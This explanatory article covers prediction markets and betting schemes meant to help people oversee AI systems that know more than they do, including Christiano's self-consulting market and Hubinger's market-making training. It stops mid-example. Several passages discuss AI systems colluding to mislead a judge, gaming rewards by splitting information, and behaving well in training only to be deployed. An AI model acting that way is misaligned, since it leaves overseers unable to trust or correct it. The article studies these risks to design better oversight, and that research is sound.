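# Can markets that forecast answers to questions about themselves elicit aligned judgment?

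## What is a market that forecasts answers to questions about itself?

A self-consulting market is a prediction market in which traders bet on how a particular person would answer a question, and that person can consult the same market before answering. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined it in a short 2016 essay, now available as Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*. He called it HCH with "market" as a superscript; "self-consulting market" is a plainer name. The design is meant to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It might let them use that knowledge without handing over the decision. If AI systems are among the traders, the price can reflect what they know, but they earn money only by predicting what the person would say.

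### Prices, settlement and honest forecasts

A prediction market sells contracts that pay according to the answer to a question. In the simplest kind, a "Yes" contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, and a "No" contract pays the reverse. People usually read the price as a probability. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, a briefing for US lawmakers, says that a Yes contract trading at $0.60 suggests a 60% chance of the event.

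That reading depends on traders' incentives. Someone who puts the chance at 70% expects a 60-cent Yes contract to return 70 cents on average, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who puts it at 50% does better buying a No contract at 40 cents, which pushes the Yes price down. The price settles when neither side expects enough profit to keep trading. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) warn in *Prediction Markets* that the market's expectation can differ from the typical expectation of its traders.

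A market price carries information about how likely an event is, but how to translate it into a probability depends on the kind of question. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compares 353 million trades on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket with what later happened. It estimates that on Kalshi, events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time in politics and 69% of the time in weather. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), a thesis on training language models to forecast, therefore slightly overrates prices by treating them as the best available stand-in for the true probabilities.

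Settlement is the step that fixes what each contract pays. On most public markets, somebody looks up the result, such as an election's certified winner or a temperature recorded by a weather station. Le finds that 98.6% of Kalshi markets past their closing date have a definite yes or no result. Settlement is easy on these markets because they have ground truth, a correct answer established independently of the market. A market on whether a research plan is sound has no such answer to look up.

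An organiser can also buy honest forecasts without any trading, by paying forecasters under a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome expects to earn the most by reporting their true belief. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier, who in 1950 was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. Brier's rule penalises a forecast p by (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

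Take a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70%. If she reports 0.7, her penalty is 0.09 when it rains and 0.49 when it stays dry, so she expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 0.9, the same sum comes to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Hedging at 0.5 also costs her 0.25. For a true belief q the expected penalty is always

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when she reports p = q. Many reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1. Trading profit is also an imperfect measure of honesty, because a trader can raise it by betting heavily on near-certain events. This is one reason *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, prefers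 Brier's rule.

### Judging work by systems that know more

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) argues that a scoring rule can value information only when there is a ground truth to score against. Otherwise, human buyers or graders have to value it.

Much AI training already depends on people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training shifts the model towards answers that rate well. A rater who knows less than the model can only reward what looks good given the information she has. This may be quite different from her considered judgment, which is what she would conclude after enough time, evidence and argument. Economists call this problem information asymmetry, and AI researchers call the search for remedies scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks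 from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Bowman and colleagues' 2022 definition of scalable oversight as the supervision of systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task calls for.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured the difficulty in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using five experiments with 507 human judgments on ten scientific and technical topics unfamiliar to most people. In one condition, a judge chose between a true and a false statement, questioned an AI adviser that argued for one of them, and chose again. The adviser defended the true statement in some runs and the false one in others. Accuracy went from 51% before the questioning to 49% after it. The judges could not tell when the adviser was right, even though they could ask it anything. In another condition, two AI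 systems argued opposite sides and accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, so the form of the help matters a good deal.

The volume of AI output makes the problem worse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and nobody can read all of it carefully. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a frontier lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

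### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano arrived at the idea of the market by first considering an ideal judge. For example, a woman might have a machine that answers questions by perfectly imitating what she would do if asked them. The imitated woman has the same machine, so she can consult an imitation of herself, who can consult another, and so on. Christiano called this arrangement HCH, for "humans consulting HCH".

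In symbols, write H(Q, M) for the answer that person H gives to question Q when she can consult machine M. HCH is then a machine for which

M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q.

An endless series of copies of H is useful only if she does some of the work at each level. If she forwards every question unchanged, no copy ever answers anything. If she instead splits a hard question into easier ones, sends those to the machine, combines the replies, and answers the easiest questions herself, the process ends, and the H who was asked the original question has had help from many copies of herself. This is amplification, which makes a judge more capable by giving her help while keeping her values. Iterated amplification, a training method from Christiano and colleagues, has the same structure. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes it as breaking hard evaluation problems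 into simpler ones that people can supervise and recombine.

Christiano thought HCH the best precisely specified model available of "a human's enlightened judgment", and in the next breath called it "pretty problematic". Nor can anyone build it, since nobody has a perfect imitation of a person. So he listed versions that put a real component where the perfect imitation had been. One uses the guesses of a prediction algorithm. Another uses a reinforcement learning algorithm, which searches for the output that the person, with help from the same system, would score highest. The third is the market, which he defined as "market estimates about humans consulting" that very market:

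M(Q) = the market's estimate of H(Q, M).

This market can be built because the person in the formula consults the actual, imperfect market and can therefore give an answer that settles the bets. Bets on what the ideal HCH would say could never be settled. Christiano pointed out the same obstacle for the reinforcement learning version, where nobody can train a system on the ideal HCH by ordinary means because nobody can give feedback on what it would say.

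### One question, two subquestions and an audit

Christiano's definition leaves open how the bets settle. The market would have little point if the judge had to answer every question, but his essays on human oversight contain a rule that rarely requires an answer. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, an automated system flips a biased coin whenever it needs human feedback, and consults a person with some small probability, say 0.001%. In every case it acts on its prediction of what the person would have said. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* adds that the choice of which cases to check should come after the system has committed itself. If the system cannot predict the coin, it cannot limit its good behavior to the cases that someone will check.

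Both essays have a single AI predictor in mind, but the rule carries over to a market. An audit is an occasion on which the judge really answers. On unaudited questions the organiser refunds the bets, and the price serves as the answer. (Which questions the judge audits can itself distort the prices.)

Suppose an AI system has drafted a plan to rebuild a dam's spillway, and the judge is an experienced official at the water authority who has no training in hydrology. The question is whether the plan is safe to approve.

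1. The market opens Yes and No contracts on the judge's answer. A market maker, here a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of trades, starts Yes at 50 cents. Traders, some of them AI systems that can run flood models, bring it down to 34.
2. The coin comes up for an audit. Otherwise 34 cents would have been the market's output.
3. The judge cannot assess the plan as a whole, so she puts two subquestions to the same market. Does the plan allow for a large enough flood? Would the concrete survive the flow? Yes trades at 20 cents on the flood and 85 cents on the concrete.
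4. She takes the 20 cents as the chance that she herself would say yes if she looked into the flood question with the market's help. That is low enough to worry her, and she answers no.
5. Each No contract on the main question pays $1. A trader who bought No at 66 cents gains 34 cents, and a trader who bought Yes at 34 cents loses the lot.

The subquestions can be audited too. On another day, the coin flip may select the flood question for an audit. The judge will then ask the market which rainfall record the plan relies on, and keep asking until she reaches something she can check herself, such as a figure in a published table. The possibility of an audit gives traders a reason to price the subquestions carefully.

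The market refers to itself because the judge looks at the two prices before she answers. At the first step, a trader had to guess her answer, which depends on prices from the same market the trader is trading in. Suppose the trader thinks there is a 60% chance that the flood question will trade low when the judge looks. The trader expects her to approve the plan with probability 10% if the price is low and 70% if it is high. The contract is then worth 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.34, or 34 cents, which is where it traded. So the contract's price was partly a forecast of another price in the same market, which in turn depended on further prices below it.

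The loop can be even tighter, because the definition lets the judge ask the market the same question she is trying to answer. The price and her answer then depend on each other, and working out when a self-consistent price exists takes some mathematics.

### Two hopes and a doubt

Christiano hoped that, in the best case, the market and its related designs would each be as capable as the component inside them, which for the market means the traders. He also hoped that each system would agree with the person's enlightened judgment, for instance as HCH would evaluate it, at least if the person was "suitably prudent and wise". In the dam example, the traders would supply the hydrology and the judge the standard for what counts as safe enough.

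The market cannot be more capable than its traders, and Christiano did not know whether to expect it to match them. His intuition was that the reinforcement learning version probably could match its algorithm, while for the prediction and market versions the prospect was "much dicier". He gave no argument for the ranking, but a plausible one is that the reinforcement learning version can search for any output the judge would score well on sight, including outputs she would never have come up with, while the market has to predict what she will say herself. For example, an AI trader might know that the spillway plan is safe, but for a reason that no set of subquestions would bring the judge to accept. The trader would then profit by betting that she will say no, so its knowledge of dams affects the price only to the extent that it can influence her answer.

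The second hope is in tension with the first. Christiano wrote that "the more guarded the human, the less capable the system", though also the more likely it is to reflect that person's interests. A judge who ignores every price about hydrology keeps the traders' mistakes and tricks out of her answer, but she also loses their knowledge of hydrology. If she instead acts on every price she sees, she gets their knowledge along with their mistakes and tricks, and she relies on a price of 20 cents on the flood question to decide a matter she has never examined. Christiano left open whether a prudent person could have a system that is both capable and likely to reflect her interests. Audits of the subquestions help somewhat by giving her a track record to go by, but that record measures how well the market predicts her judgments, not how well the traders understand dams.

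### Three kinds of self-reference

People use the idea of a market about itself for at least three arrangements, and an objection to one often misses the others.

| What traders forecast | Example | What settles the bet |
|---|---|---|
| The answer of a judge who reads the price | Yes pays $1 if the judge, after consulting this market, calls the plan safe | The judge's answer |
| The market's own later price | Yes on "the plan is safe" pays whatever its price is at Friday's close | Friday's price |
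| Whether a statement about the price is true | Yes pays $1 if this contract trades below 50 cents at noon on Friday | The price record at noon |

The self-consulting market belongs in the top row because the judge's decision, rather than any market price, determines what its contracts pay. It is easy to confuse with the self-resolving market in the row below, because the trader in the dam example also had to guess future prices. But if the judge had seen a price of 20 cents on the flood question, disbelieved it and approved the plan, the Yes contracts on the main question would still have paid $1.

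In a self-resolving market, nobody outside the trading rules on the question, so the market can run where no judge is available. However, traders who all converge on a wrong price can all receive payouts. *From prediction markets to interpretable collective intelligence* (2022) presents a theoretical model of such a market as a way to estimate a consensus probability among experts, and argues from sports-betting data that its principles would carry over to practice. The argument is detailed, but the paper acknowledges that it is not fully rigorous.

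A contract on a statement about its own price doesn't need a judge or a stand-in for the truth, because anyone can look up the price at noon on Friday. But buying the contract because it looks cheap can push its price above 50 cents and make the statement false.

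## How could bets on a judge's verdict save the judge's time?

The judge in a self-consulting market has to answer some questions herself, because otherwise no bet ever settles. Christiano had already proposed a way to limit this work in *Of arguments and wagers*, which he wrote in 2014, two years before he defined the market, and republished in 2020. In that scheme, two experts bet on what a judge will believe, and she hears their arguments only if the bets pay for her time. He was thinking of people who delegate decisions to very intelligent machines, where the overseer's time is scarcer than the arguers'.

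### Alice, Bob and Judy

Alice tries to persuade Judy that a higher minimum wage would reduce poverty at a reasonable cost, and Bob tries to persuade her that it wouldn't. Judy could decide between them if she studied the question for long enough, but she would rather not spend the time. So she proposes a bet: the loser of the argument pays the winner $100. If either of them declines, she can declare the case settled. If both accept, she hears them out and settles the bet according to what she ends up believing, even if that belief is wrong.

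Judy would also like to know how likely each side is to convince her, and for that she needs to find the odds at which they will bet. Suppose both are happy to risk $2 to win $1. Each then claims at least a two-thirds chance of winning, and they can't both be right. Judy can take the other side of both bets. The loser pays her $2 and she pays the winner $1, so she makes $1 whichever way she decides. Because her profit doesn't depend on her verdict, it gives her no reason to favour either side.

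This gap nearly always appears when the stakes are tiny. Alice would probably risk ten cents to win one cent, whatever she believed, for a chance to make her case. Judy therefore keeps raising the stakes. If the odds meet, say at 70% for Alice, Judy has her estimate without hearing the argument. If the gap persists until her guaranteed profit is enough to pay for the time it takes to hear the argument, she hears it.

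The size of the stakes follows from the size of the disagreement. Let Alice pay *a* for a contract that returns $1 if she wins, and let Bob pay *b* for one that returns $1 if he wins. Judy collects a + b and pays out $1, so on S pairs of contracts she makes

S(a + b − 1).

If each expert is 60% confident, Judy makes 20 cents a pair. A hearing that costs her $100 of time then needs 500 pairs, for which Alice and Bob each put up $300. If each is only 51% confident, the same hearing needs 5,000 pairs and $2,550 from each, so small disagreements are very expensive to bring to Judy.

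Alice and Bob also jointly pay for the hearing. In the first case, they put in $600 and get back $500. Having to pay gives them a reason to settle out of court. They can do more research, consult another expert, or pay Judy for her opinion on one key point, and then bet at odds that reflect what they learned.

Readers of the essay doubted that such odds would mean much. One, cousin_it, objected that they would depend on which expert was richer and so more willing to take risks. Christiano answered that the scheme needs only somebody willing to risk as much as Judy's time is worth. Sebastian Marshall pointed out that a person who is 99% sure might still refuse to bet at 80 to 1, because an informed opponent's willingness to take the other side suggests that the person is mistaken. Marshall's problem seems harder to solve, and it would pull confident experts' odds towards even odds.

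### Bets inside the argument

So far the bets have saved Judy's time only when the experts nearly agree. Betting on parts of the argument saves more. If Alice summarises what a study found and Bob thinks the study is too flawed to use, he can offer a rival summary, and they bet on which one Judy would find more helpful. Either their odds converge and she uses those odds in deciding the main question, or the gap between their odds pays for her to look into the study.

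Judy reads the odds on each claim as what she would have believed if she had checked it. She may be unable to check the claim directly, and in that case she would rely on further bets about the claims beneath it. This is the same arrangement as the dam official's subquestions, with the difference that a dispute between experts, rather than a coin flip, calls the judge in. (Auditing only disputed questions has its own effects on prices.)

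Christiano added a rule against winning on a technicality. Judy may use everything she has learned during the argument, but she must read each claim as she would have read it at the start. If Bob says that an algorithm is "efficient", he can't later defend the claim by explaining that specialists use the word for anything that runs in polynomial time, unless Judy would have understood it that way at the start.

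Christiano suggested that in a long argument, the experts could bet with "attention points" instead of dollars. One point might represent one minute of Judy's time. She hands out one point for each minute she is willing to give the whole matter, and an expert who runs out can make no more claims. This also addresses the complaint about wealth, since Judy chooses how many points each expert starts with.

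The stakes on each claim have to be small enough that luck doesn't decide the argument. Christiano's rule of thumb is that with N comparable claims, no claim should put more than about 1/√N of the pool at stake. The reason is that wins and losses partly cancel. If an expert makes N independent even bets of s points each, the typical swing in her total is s√N. Keeping that below a pool of P points requires

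s ≤ P/√N.

With 600 points and 100 claims, the limit is 60 points a claim. A careful organiser would stay well below that, because an ordinary run of bad luck could still empty an account. At the limit, the 100 stakes add up to 6,000 points, ten times the pool, so Judy can back claims that would take her 6,000 minutes to check by promising only 600 minutes. Christiano wrote that the gap can grow exponentially if each claim rests on a further round of bets.

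He left several questions open, including how Judy should estimate how long a dispute will take her. She could guess, or the experts could bet on that too.

### Counting trees

Christiano's example is an argument about how many trees North America has. Alice and Bob both know the answer, Judy knows nothing about it, and Bob wants to mislead her. Alice and Bob give separate figures for Canada, the United States and Mexico, then for the land on either side of the Mississippi, and so on down to a single hill.

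Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there are 600 billion trees and Bob claims 900 billion. Whenever they divide an area in two, Bob's figures for the halves must add up to his figure for the whole. His total is 50% too high, so his figure for at least one half must also be at least 50% too high, and Alice picks such a half each time. Bob can concentrate the exaggeration in a small area, which makes it more blatant there, but he can't spread it so thinly that it disappears.

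The three countries cover about 22 million square kilometres, or 2.2 billion hectares. Halving that area 31 times leaves about one hectare. Alice says it has 400 trees and Bob says at least 600. Judy can settle this by counting the trees on that one hectare, and she then knows whom to believe about the 31 larger areas. If Bob foresees this, he won't bet on his figure in the first place, and Judy won't have to count anything.

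Real experts would honestly disagree about many of the figures, and Christiano expected them to combine several methods of estimation instead of dividing up a map. The argument still requires that a false total imply a false part, and that Judy can correctly judge the smallest part, which is a hectare in the example. A plan for an experiment or a judgment of a country's intentions may not break down into parts she can judge correctly.

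### When does a lie stop paying?

Suppose Bob gains V if Judy believes a lie, and she would fall for it with probability p if she heard the argument. He bets s on it at even odds. On average he gains

pV − (1 − 2p)s.

When p is below one half, the lie becomes unprofitable on average once s exceeds pV/(1 − 2p). If Judy would fall for it one time in ten, any stake above V/8 deters him. If she would fall for it four times in ten, the stake must be above 2V. When p is above one half, no stake deters him, and larger stakes raise his expected profit.

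Carro and colleagues' experiments on AI advisers give a rough idea of how often people judge wrongly. Even when two AI systems argued opposite sides, the judges chose the false statement 42% of the time. With such judges, Bob would have to stake more than two and a half times what the lie was worth to him. Breaking the dispute into smaller ones helps if the bet is then on a question where p is close to zero, such as how many trees are in a hectare.

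Now suppose Bob is lying and both experts correctly expect a 90% chance that Judy would side with him. Alice knows the truth, but she won't bet on herself at odds that imply more than a 10% chance of winning. Their odds meet at 90% for the lie, so Judy never hears the case. She correctly takes 90% as the chance that she would have believed the lie, but she still comes away misled. Replacing the dispute rule with random audits wouldn't help, because she would fall for the lie during an audit too.

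When cousin_it worried that two AI experts might cooperate to mislead Judy, Christiano replied that the scheme works if one of the experts argues for the truth, and is "in trouble" if both want to push her toward the same wrong answer. He was counting on enough experts who "want to argue for the truth because it is the truth". That condition seems too weak, because an honest expert who expects Judy to be fooled loses money by backing the truth. The scheme also needs a judge who would probably get the answer right after hearing both sides.

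### Forecasting one researcher's verdicts

A small trial in 2019 tested whether outsiders can predict a judge's verdicts. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the claims in popular books, picked ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution. One was that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate friendlier to industry than continental Europe's. Forecasters predicted how credible she would find each claim after about 45 minutes of research. As with random audits, they didn't know which claims she would examine. She then drew eight at random and spent six hours in total researching them.

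*[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* reports the results as logarithmic scores, where zero is perfect. A group of 19 forecasters, recruited from the organisers' circles, averaged about −0.5, roughly the score for being 70% confident of something that turns out true. Van Nostrand's own three-minute guesses scored about −4, roughly the score for giving a 5% chance to something that then happens. Paid workers from an online platform did about as badly as her guesses, but they did not know whose judgment they were predicting.

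The forecasters cost about 20% more than having Van Nostrand do the research herself, and the same amount of money bought about 73% as much information when spent on them. This implies that they supplied nearly nine-tenths of the information her research would have. Most of their information came from the first two predictions on each claim, so a smaller group might have been better value.

The judge examined eight out of ten claims, so the trial provides much more evidence about predicting her verdicts than about saving her time. The organisers argued that forecasters could cover 100 claims while she still checked only a handful. Rewards would then have to rise to match, because each forecast would be much less likely to count.

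In the trial, Van Nostrand also saw the forecasters' sources and reasoning before she reached her verdicts, but not their probabilities or overall opinions. This probably made her better informed, as a self-consulting market is supposed to do. It also made her easier to predict, and the organisers listed a "self-fulfilling prophecy" among the possible biases. She changed none of her answers when she later saw the forecasts. Nobody checked her verdicts against an independent record of the truth, so how much to trust the forecasts depends on how much one trusts her.

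Forty-five minutes of reading is also a limited substitute for considered judgment. *How To Make Prediction Markets Useful For Alignment Work*, a 2022 proposal by an AI alignment researcher, suggests that researchers open markets on how they will rank various lines of work by importance in a few years. They could then use the prices to identify work they might later regret having ignored.

### Predicting jurors who hand out money

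Ethereum, a blockchain platform, relies on thousands of pieces of free software, and its supporters want to fund them in proportion to their importance. With deep funding, they try to do this by predicting what human jurors would say. A juror compares two projects and states how many times more valuable one is than the other. Models and traders predict the resulting weights, which determine how the money is divided.

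Jurors check only some of the projects, and traders don't know which. In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta compare the traders to students who study every topic because any of them might come up in the exam. The design also addresses juror bias. An informed trader would price a project at its true value plus the bias she expects from the jury. Yeung and colleagues argue that if the organisers hide who the jurors are, she can't predict the bias and will trade towards the true value. This works for individual jurors' quirks, but traders can still predict a bias that most jurors share, so it stays in the price.

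How well anyone can predict jurors depends on how consistent they are. *Deepfunding Jury Analysis* (2025) examined 611 comparisons by 51 jurors. When two jurors judged the same pair of projects, they picked the same winner 63% of the time for Ethereum's core projects and 89% of the time for more varied supporting software, though the samples were small (60 and 28 pairs). If jurors vote independently, 63% agreement means that even a perfect forecaster could correctly predict a single juror's choice at most about 75% of the time. Jurors who thought for longer gave much the same answers on the core projects, and the analysis cites this as a reason to ask for more and faster decisions. But it had no ground truth to compare the answers with, and half of the decisions on core projects took under three minutes.

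Jurors were even less reliable at judging how much more valuable one project was than another than at judging which was more valuable. Allan Niemerg, who built the jurors' voting app, found in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that their median answer rated one project five times as valuable as the other, while the weights that best fitted all their answers implied a median ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated a project 999 times as valuable as another, which helped give that project about a quarter of all the funding in the fitted weights.

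A trial in late 2025 used about 700 comparisons of 45 projects to score 30 models and to settle a market in which traders staked over $10,000. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, an update from the organisers, five of the ten model builders who received a trading subsidy made a profit and three made a small loss. The organisers put about $44,000 into the market so that traders would always have someone to trade with, and got about $38,000 back. They count the $6,000 they lost as the price of the information. That is fair only if the final prices were closer to the jurors' views than the starting prices, and the organisers assume this in the update without showing it.

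The next round put $350,000 at stake across 98 projects and their dependencies. At the time of the update, about 50 evaluators had supplied about 500 judgments, and traders had made only $1,500 in trades, very little for prices that would direct so much money. Even small amounts of jurors' time were hard to get. Niemerg reports that the public launch of the new app brought in about 20 serious jurors, and that the best data came from meeting with software maintainers in person.

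To make jurors' work easier, the app shows an AI model's suggestion beside each comparison. For dependencies, it fills in a complete set of AI-generated weights, and the maintainer corrects those that look wrong, typically four to seven. The market's opening prices came from the same weights. A forecaster can exploit this without knowing anything about software. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Anas reasoned that most jurors would probably edit only a few values, and so treated the pre-filled weights as the best guide to their verdict. This is sound forecasting, but if most entrants do the same, the organisers mostly get back the AI model's first guess, with the jurors' approval.

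Other entrants' findings about the jurors were less circular. In a second entry in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Anas ranked the core projects by how much other software depended on them, an obvious measure of importance. The ranking had a slight negative correlation with the jury's (−0.13) because the jurors favoured end products and technical specifications that no other software builds on. An entry in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, from the earlier round, worked out the weights from the jurors' choices alone.

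Both cases raise the question of whether the jurors were right. David Gasquez won Gitcoin's *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* contest in 2025 with a model that predicted how a grant round would divide its money. In his notes on *Deep Funding*, he complains that nobody can test whether the final weights are any good. He also asks why the organisers don't use the jurors' comparisons to pay projects directly, without a market. A market can be worthwhile when it covers projects that no juror has time for, but the 2025 trial already had plenty of judgments, with 700 comparisons for 45 projects.

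### A market for the best explanation

A judge can't learn from a price of 20 cents why a plan is unsafe. In *Markets that explain via markets to pick a best*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a way to buy the reasons too, which needs a trustworthy but expensive judge for just one comparison.

1. The organiser offers a prize for the best explanation. Anyone can enter by posting a bond, and every entry is public.
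2. Traders bet on which entry will win, with contracts that pay $1 if it does.
3. After the deadline, the organiser picks a random moment and draws two entries, using their prices at that moment as the probabilities. An entry trading at 40 cents has a 40% chance on each draw.
4. The judge picks the better of the two. Earlier entrants can challenge the winner as a copy of their own work, and lose their bond if the challenge fails.
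5. The winner takes the prize and the bets pay out.

The organiser can use the highest-priced entry as soon as the deadline passes, but still has to carry out the remaining steps so that traders have a reason to price the entries well. Hanson suspects that many institutions would do better with market estimates of an excellent judge's opinion than with the direct opinions of mediocre judges. He is fairly sure that the mechanism works, but offers no proof.

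The prices here partly determine the result they forecast. Suppose there are two entries, and the judge would prefer the first 60% of the time. If both trade at 50 cents, the first has a 25% chance of filling both places and a 50% chance of facing its rival, so it wins with probability 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55. Traders should therefore buy it at 50 cents. At 55 cents its chance of winning is about 60%, so they should buy again, and they have reason to continue until it trades near $1. The first entry is then almost certain to win, even though the judge only mildly prefers it.

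That is useful if she tends to prefer the more accurate explanation. A commenter on Hanson's proposal objected that the market would select the explanation the judge finds most satisfying, which may be neither the most accurate nor the most informative. If she picks a smooth but misleading account over a correct one 60% of the time, the same arithmetic brings the misleading account's price to nearly $1. Another commenter replied that people's ordinary explanations already have this problem, so the market wouldn't make it worse. But with a cash prize at stake, a crowd of traders would work harder to find out what pleases her than most people do when they explain something. The first commenter thought hiding the judge's identity would help somewhat. As with the Ethereum jurors, this would keep entrants from exploiting her own quirks, but they could still appeal to the tastes that most judges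 share.

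## What happens when one AI forecasts a judge's final view and another tries to change it?

Hanson's market relies on outsiders to write the explanations. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed having an AI model write them. One model, the forecaster, learns to predict what a judge will think about a question once she has heard the arguments. Another model, the trader, then writes an argument meant to move this forecast as far as possible in either direction. They take turns until the forecast stops moving.

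After training, the developers keep the forecaster and discard the trader. If training has gone well, the forecaster answers a new question as the judge would have after hearing everything relevant, without her having to hear any of it. Hubinger based the design on AI safety via debate, in which two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. His trader isn't assigned a side, so it can attack a plan in one round and defend it in the next.

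### The algorithm

For a yes-or-no question, training goes as follows.

1. The forecaster reads the question and any arguments so far, and gives a probability pₜ for "yes", where t is the number of the round.
2. The trader reads the same material, can put questions of its own to the forecaster, and writes an argument.
3. The argument joins the transcript, and the next round begins.
4. When the forecast has settled, or the rounds have run out, the judge reads the transcript and gives her own probability, j.

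Training then adjusts each model to reduce a number called its loss. The forecaster's loss for round t is

−j log pₜ − (1 − j) log(1 − pₜ).

This is a logarithmic scoring rule with the judge's final probability in place of the true outcome. It is smallest when pₜ equals j. Because the rule scores every round, including the first, against her final view, the forecaster does best if it anticipates arguments that nobody has made yet.

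The trader's loss is

−|pₜ − pₜ₊₁|,

so its reward is the distance that the forecast moves after its argument. The last round has no later forecast, so the developers can use the judge's answer instead or run the forecaster once more.

Suppose the question is again whether the spillway plan is safe to approve, and the judge ends up at 40%.

| Round | Forecast | Trader's argument | Trader's reward | Forecaster's loss |
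|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | The plan relies on a rainfall record that stops in 1990 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 30% | The spillway could carry a flood a fifth larger than any on that record | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 40% | The concrete passed its strength tests | 0 | 0.67 |

The lowest possible loss here is 0.67, because the judge is still unsure. After training on many similar questions, the forecaster should learn to open near 40%, accounting for the old rainfall record and the safety margin from the start, so the trader has nothing left to earn.

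The trained forecaster gives a number without reasons. Hubinger thought this might not be very useful, especially since some of its answers will be wrong. He also sketched a version for open-ended answers, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have since extended the idea beyond yes-or-no forecasts.

### Why a steady price might mean something

Hubinger started from an ordinary prediction market that somebody can manipulate. Suppose a Yes contract costs 40 cents, and a woman with $100, too little to move the price, can change the chance of the event. If she can raise the chance to 70%, she buys 250 Yes contracts before doing so. They are then worth $175 on average, so she expects to make $75. If she can lower the chance to 10%, she spends the $100 on No contracts at 60 cents and expects to make $50.

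In general, a budget b, a price p and a new probability q give her an expected profit of

b(q − p)/p if she raises the chance, or b(p − q)/(1 − p) if she lowers it.

Either way, she makes more the further she can move the chance from the current price. If many people like her are watching a market and its price stays at 40 cents, the price probably already reflects anything they could do, even if none of them has done it.

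In Hubinger's version, the event is the judge's final belief and the manipulations are arguments. A steady forecast then estimates what she would believe after hearing every argument that could sway her. He calls this belief her reflective equilibrium, and it is close to what Christiano wanted from a person's enlightened judgment. Hubinger argued that it should be closer to that ideal than the result of a debate, where the judge hears only the two most convincing positions.

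A steady forecast means only that the trader couldn't find a single message that would move it, because training tests one message at a time. Suppose two long technical findings would change the judge's mind together but not separately, and only one fits in a message. The trader earns nothing for sending the first, so it has no reason to send it, and the judge never sees both.

Some questions may also take longer to settle than any in the forecaster's training. A reader of the post imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about it ever since and are still confused about parts of it. If training stops after a fixed number of rounds, the forecaster may learn to predict a half-formed opinion that depends more on the judge's background than on the arguments. If training leaves out questions that don't settle in time, the forecaster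 has to extrapolate to them from easier ones. Hubinger preferred to stop when the forecast settles, but said he couldn't really predict how a neural network would extrapolate.

### Buying truth from a liar

The trader's reward goes back to an older idea from Katja Grace. To "buy a truth from a liar", she proposed paying him whenever what he tells you changes your mind. According to Hubinger, Christiano looked into the idea but eventually gave up on it because the liar could split his information into ever smaller pieces and collect a payment for each.

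A game with 100 coins shows how much this can pay. A buyer wants to know how many coins came up heads, and a seller who has seen them all gets $1 for each head by which the buyer's estimate moves. The estimate starts at 50. If the seller reveals all the results at once, it moves by about 4 heads on average, so he makes about $4. If he reveals one coin at a time, each coin moves the estimate up or down by half a head, so he makes $50. The buyer learns the same thing either way, but the seller makes more by revealing the coins one at a time because he is paid for ups and downs that would otherwise mostly cancel out.

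A trader earns nothing extra by splitting up evidence that all points the same way. In Hubinger's scheme, moving a forecast from 20% to 80% earns 0.6, whether the trader does it in one step or ten. Splitting earns more when the evidence points both ways, as it does for most hard questions.

Hubinger's remedy is a myopic trader, one that pursues only the reward of its current step. *Open Problems in Myopia*, which he coauthored, describes such an agent as never doing a worse job now to make its job easier later. A myopic seller would usually take $4 now over 50 cents now and more later. Hubinger expected a myopic trader to pick a direction and reveal everything that pushes the forecast that way. The evidence on the other side then doesn't come out until the next round.

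Hubinger considered the need for myopia more an advantage than a drawback, because he thought most other training methods need it too. For instance, a debater that cares about later debates might behave well in training so that its developers deploy it, and then stop. To rule this out, the developers would have to establish that the debater's planning ends when the debate does. The trader shouldn't plan beyond its current message, and Hubinger suspected it would be easier to detect whether a model plans ahead than to measure how far ahead it plans.

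As a check, Hubinger proposes that the judge examine both models for signs of planning, with the forecaster's help, and that training penalise what she finds. The forecaster would therefore help to inspect itself, so it would need to be good at answering questions about models' inner workings, and honest about its own, before anyone had confirmed that it was safe to rely on. When a reader pressed him on how to train a myopic trader, Hubinger said that whether his methods would work was "still pretty unknown".

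### A thousand coins

That reader was Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, who had described a case in which the trader seems to do better when the forecaster stays wrong. As in the game above, the question is how many of N coins came up heads. Both models can see all the coins, but the judge can look at only one per round, and there are far more coins than rounds. Her answer is the number of heads she has seen plus half the number of coins she hasn't seen.

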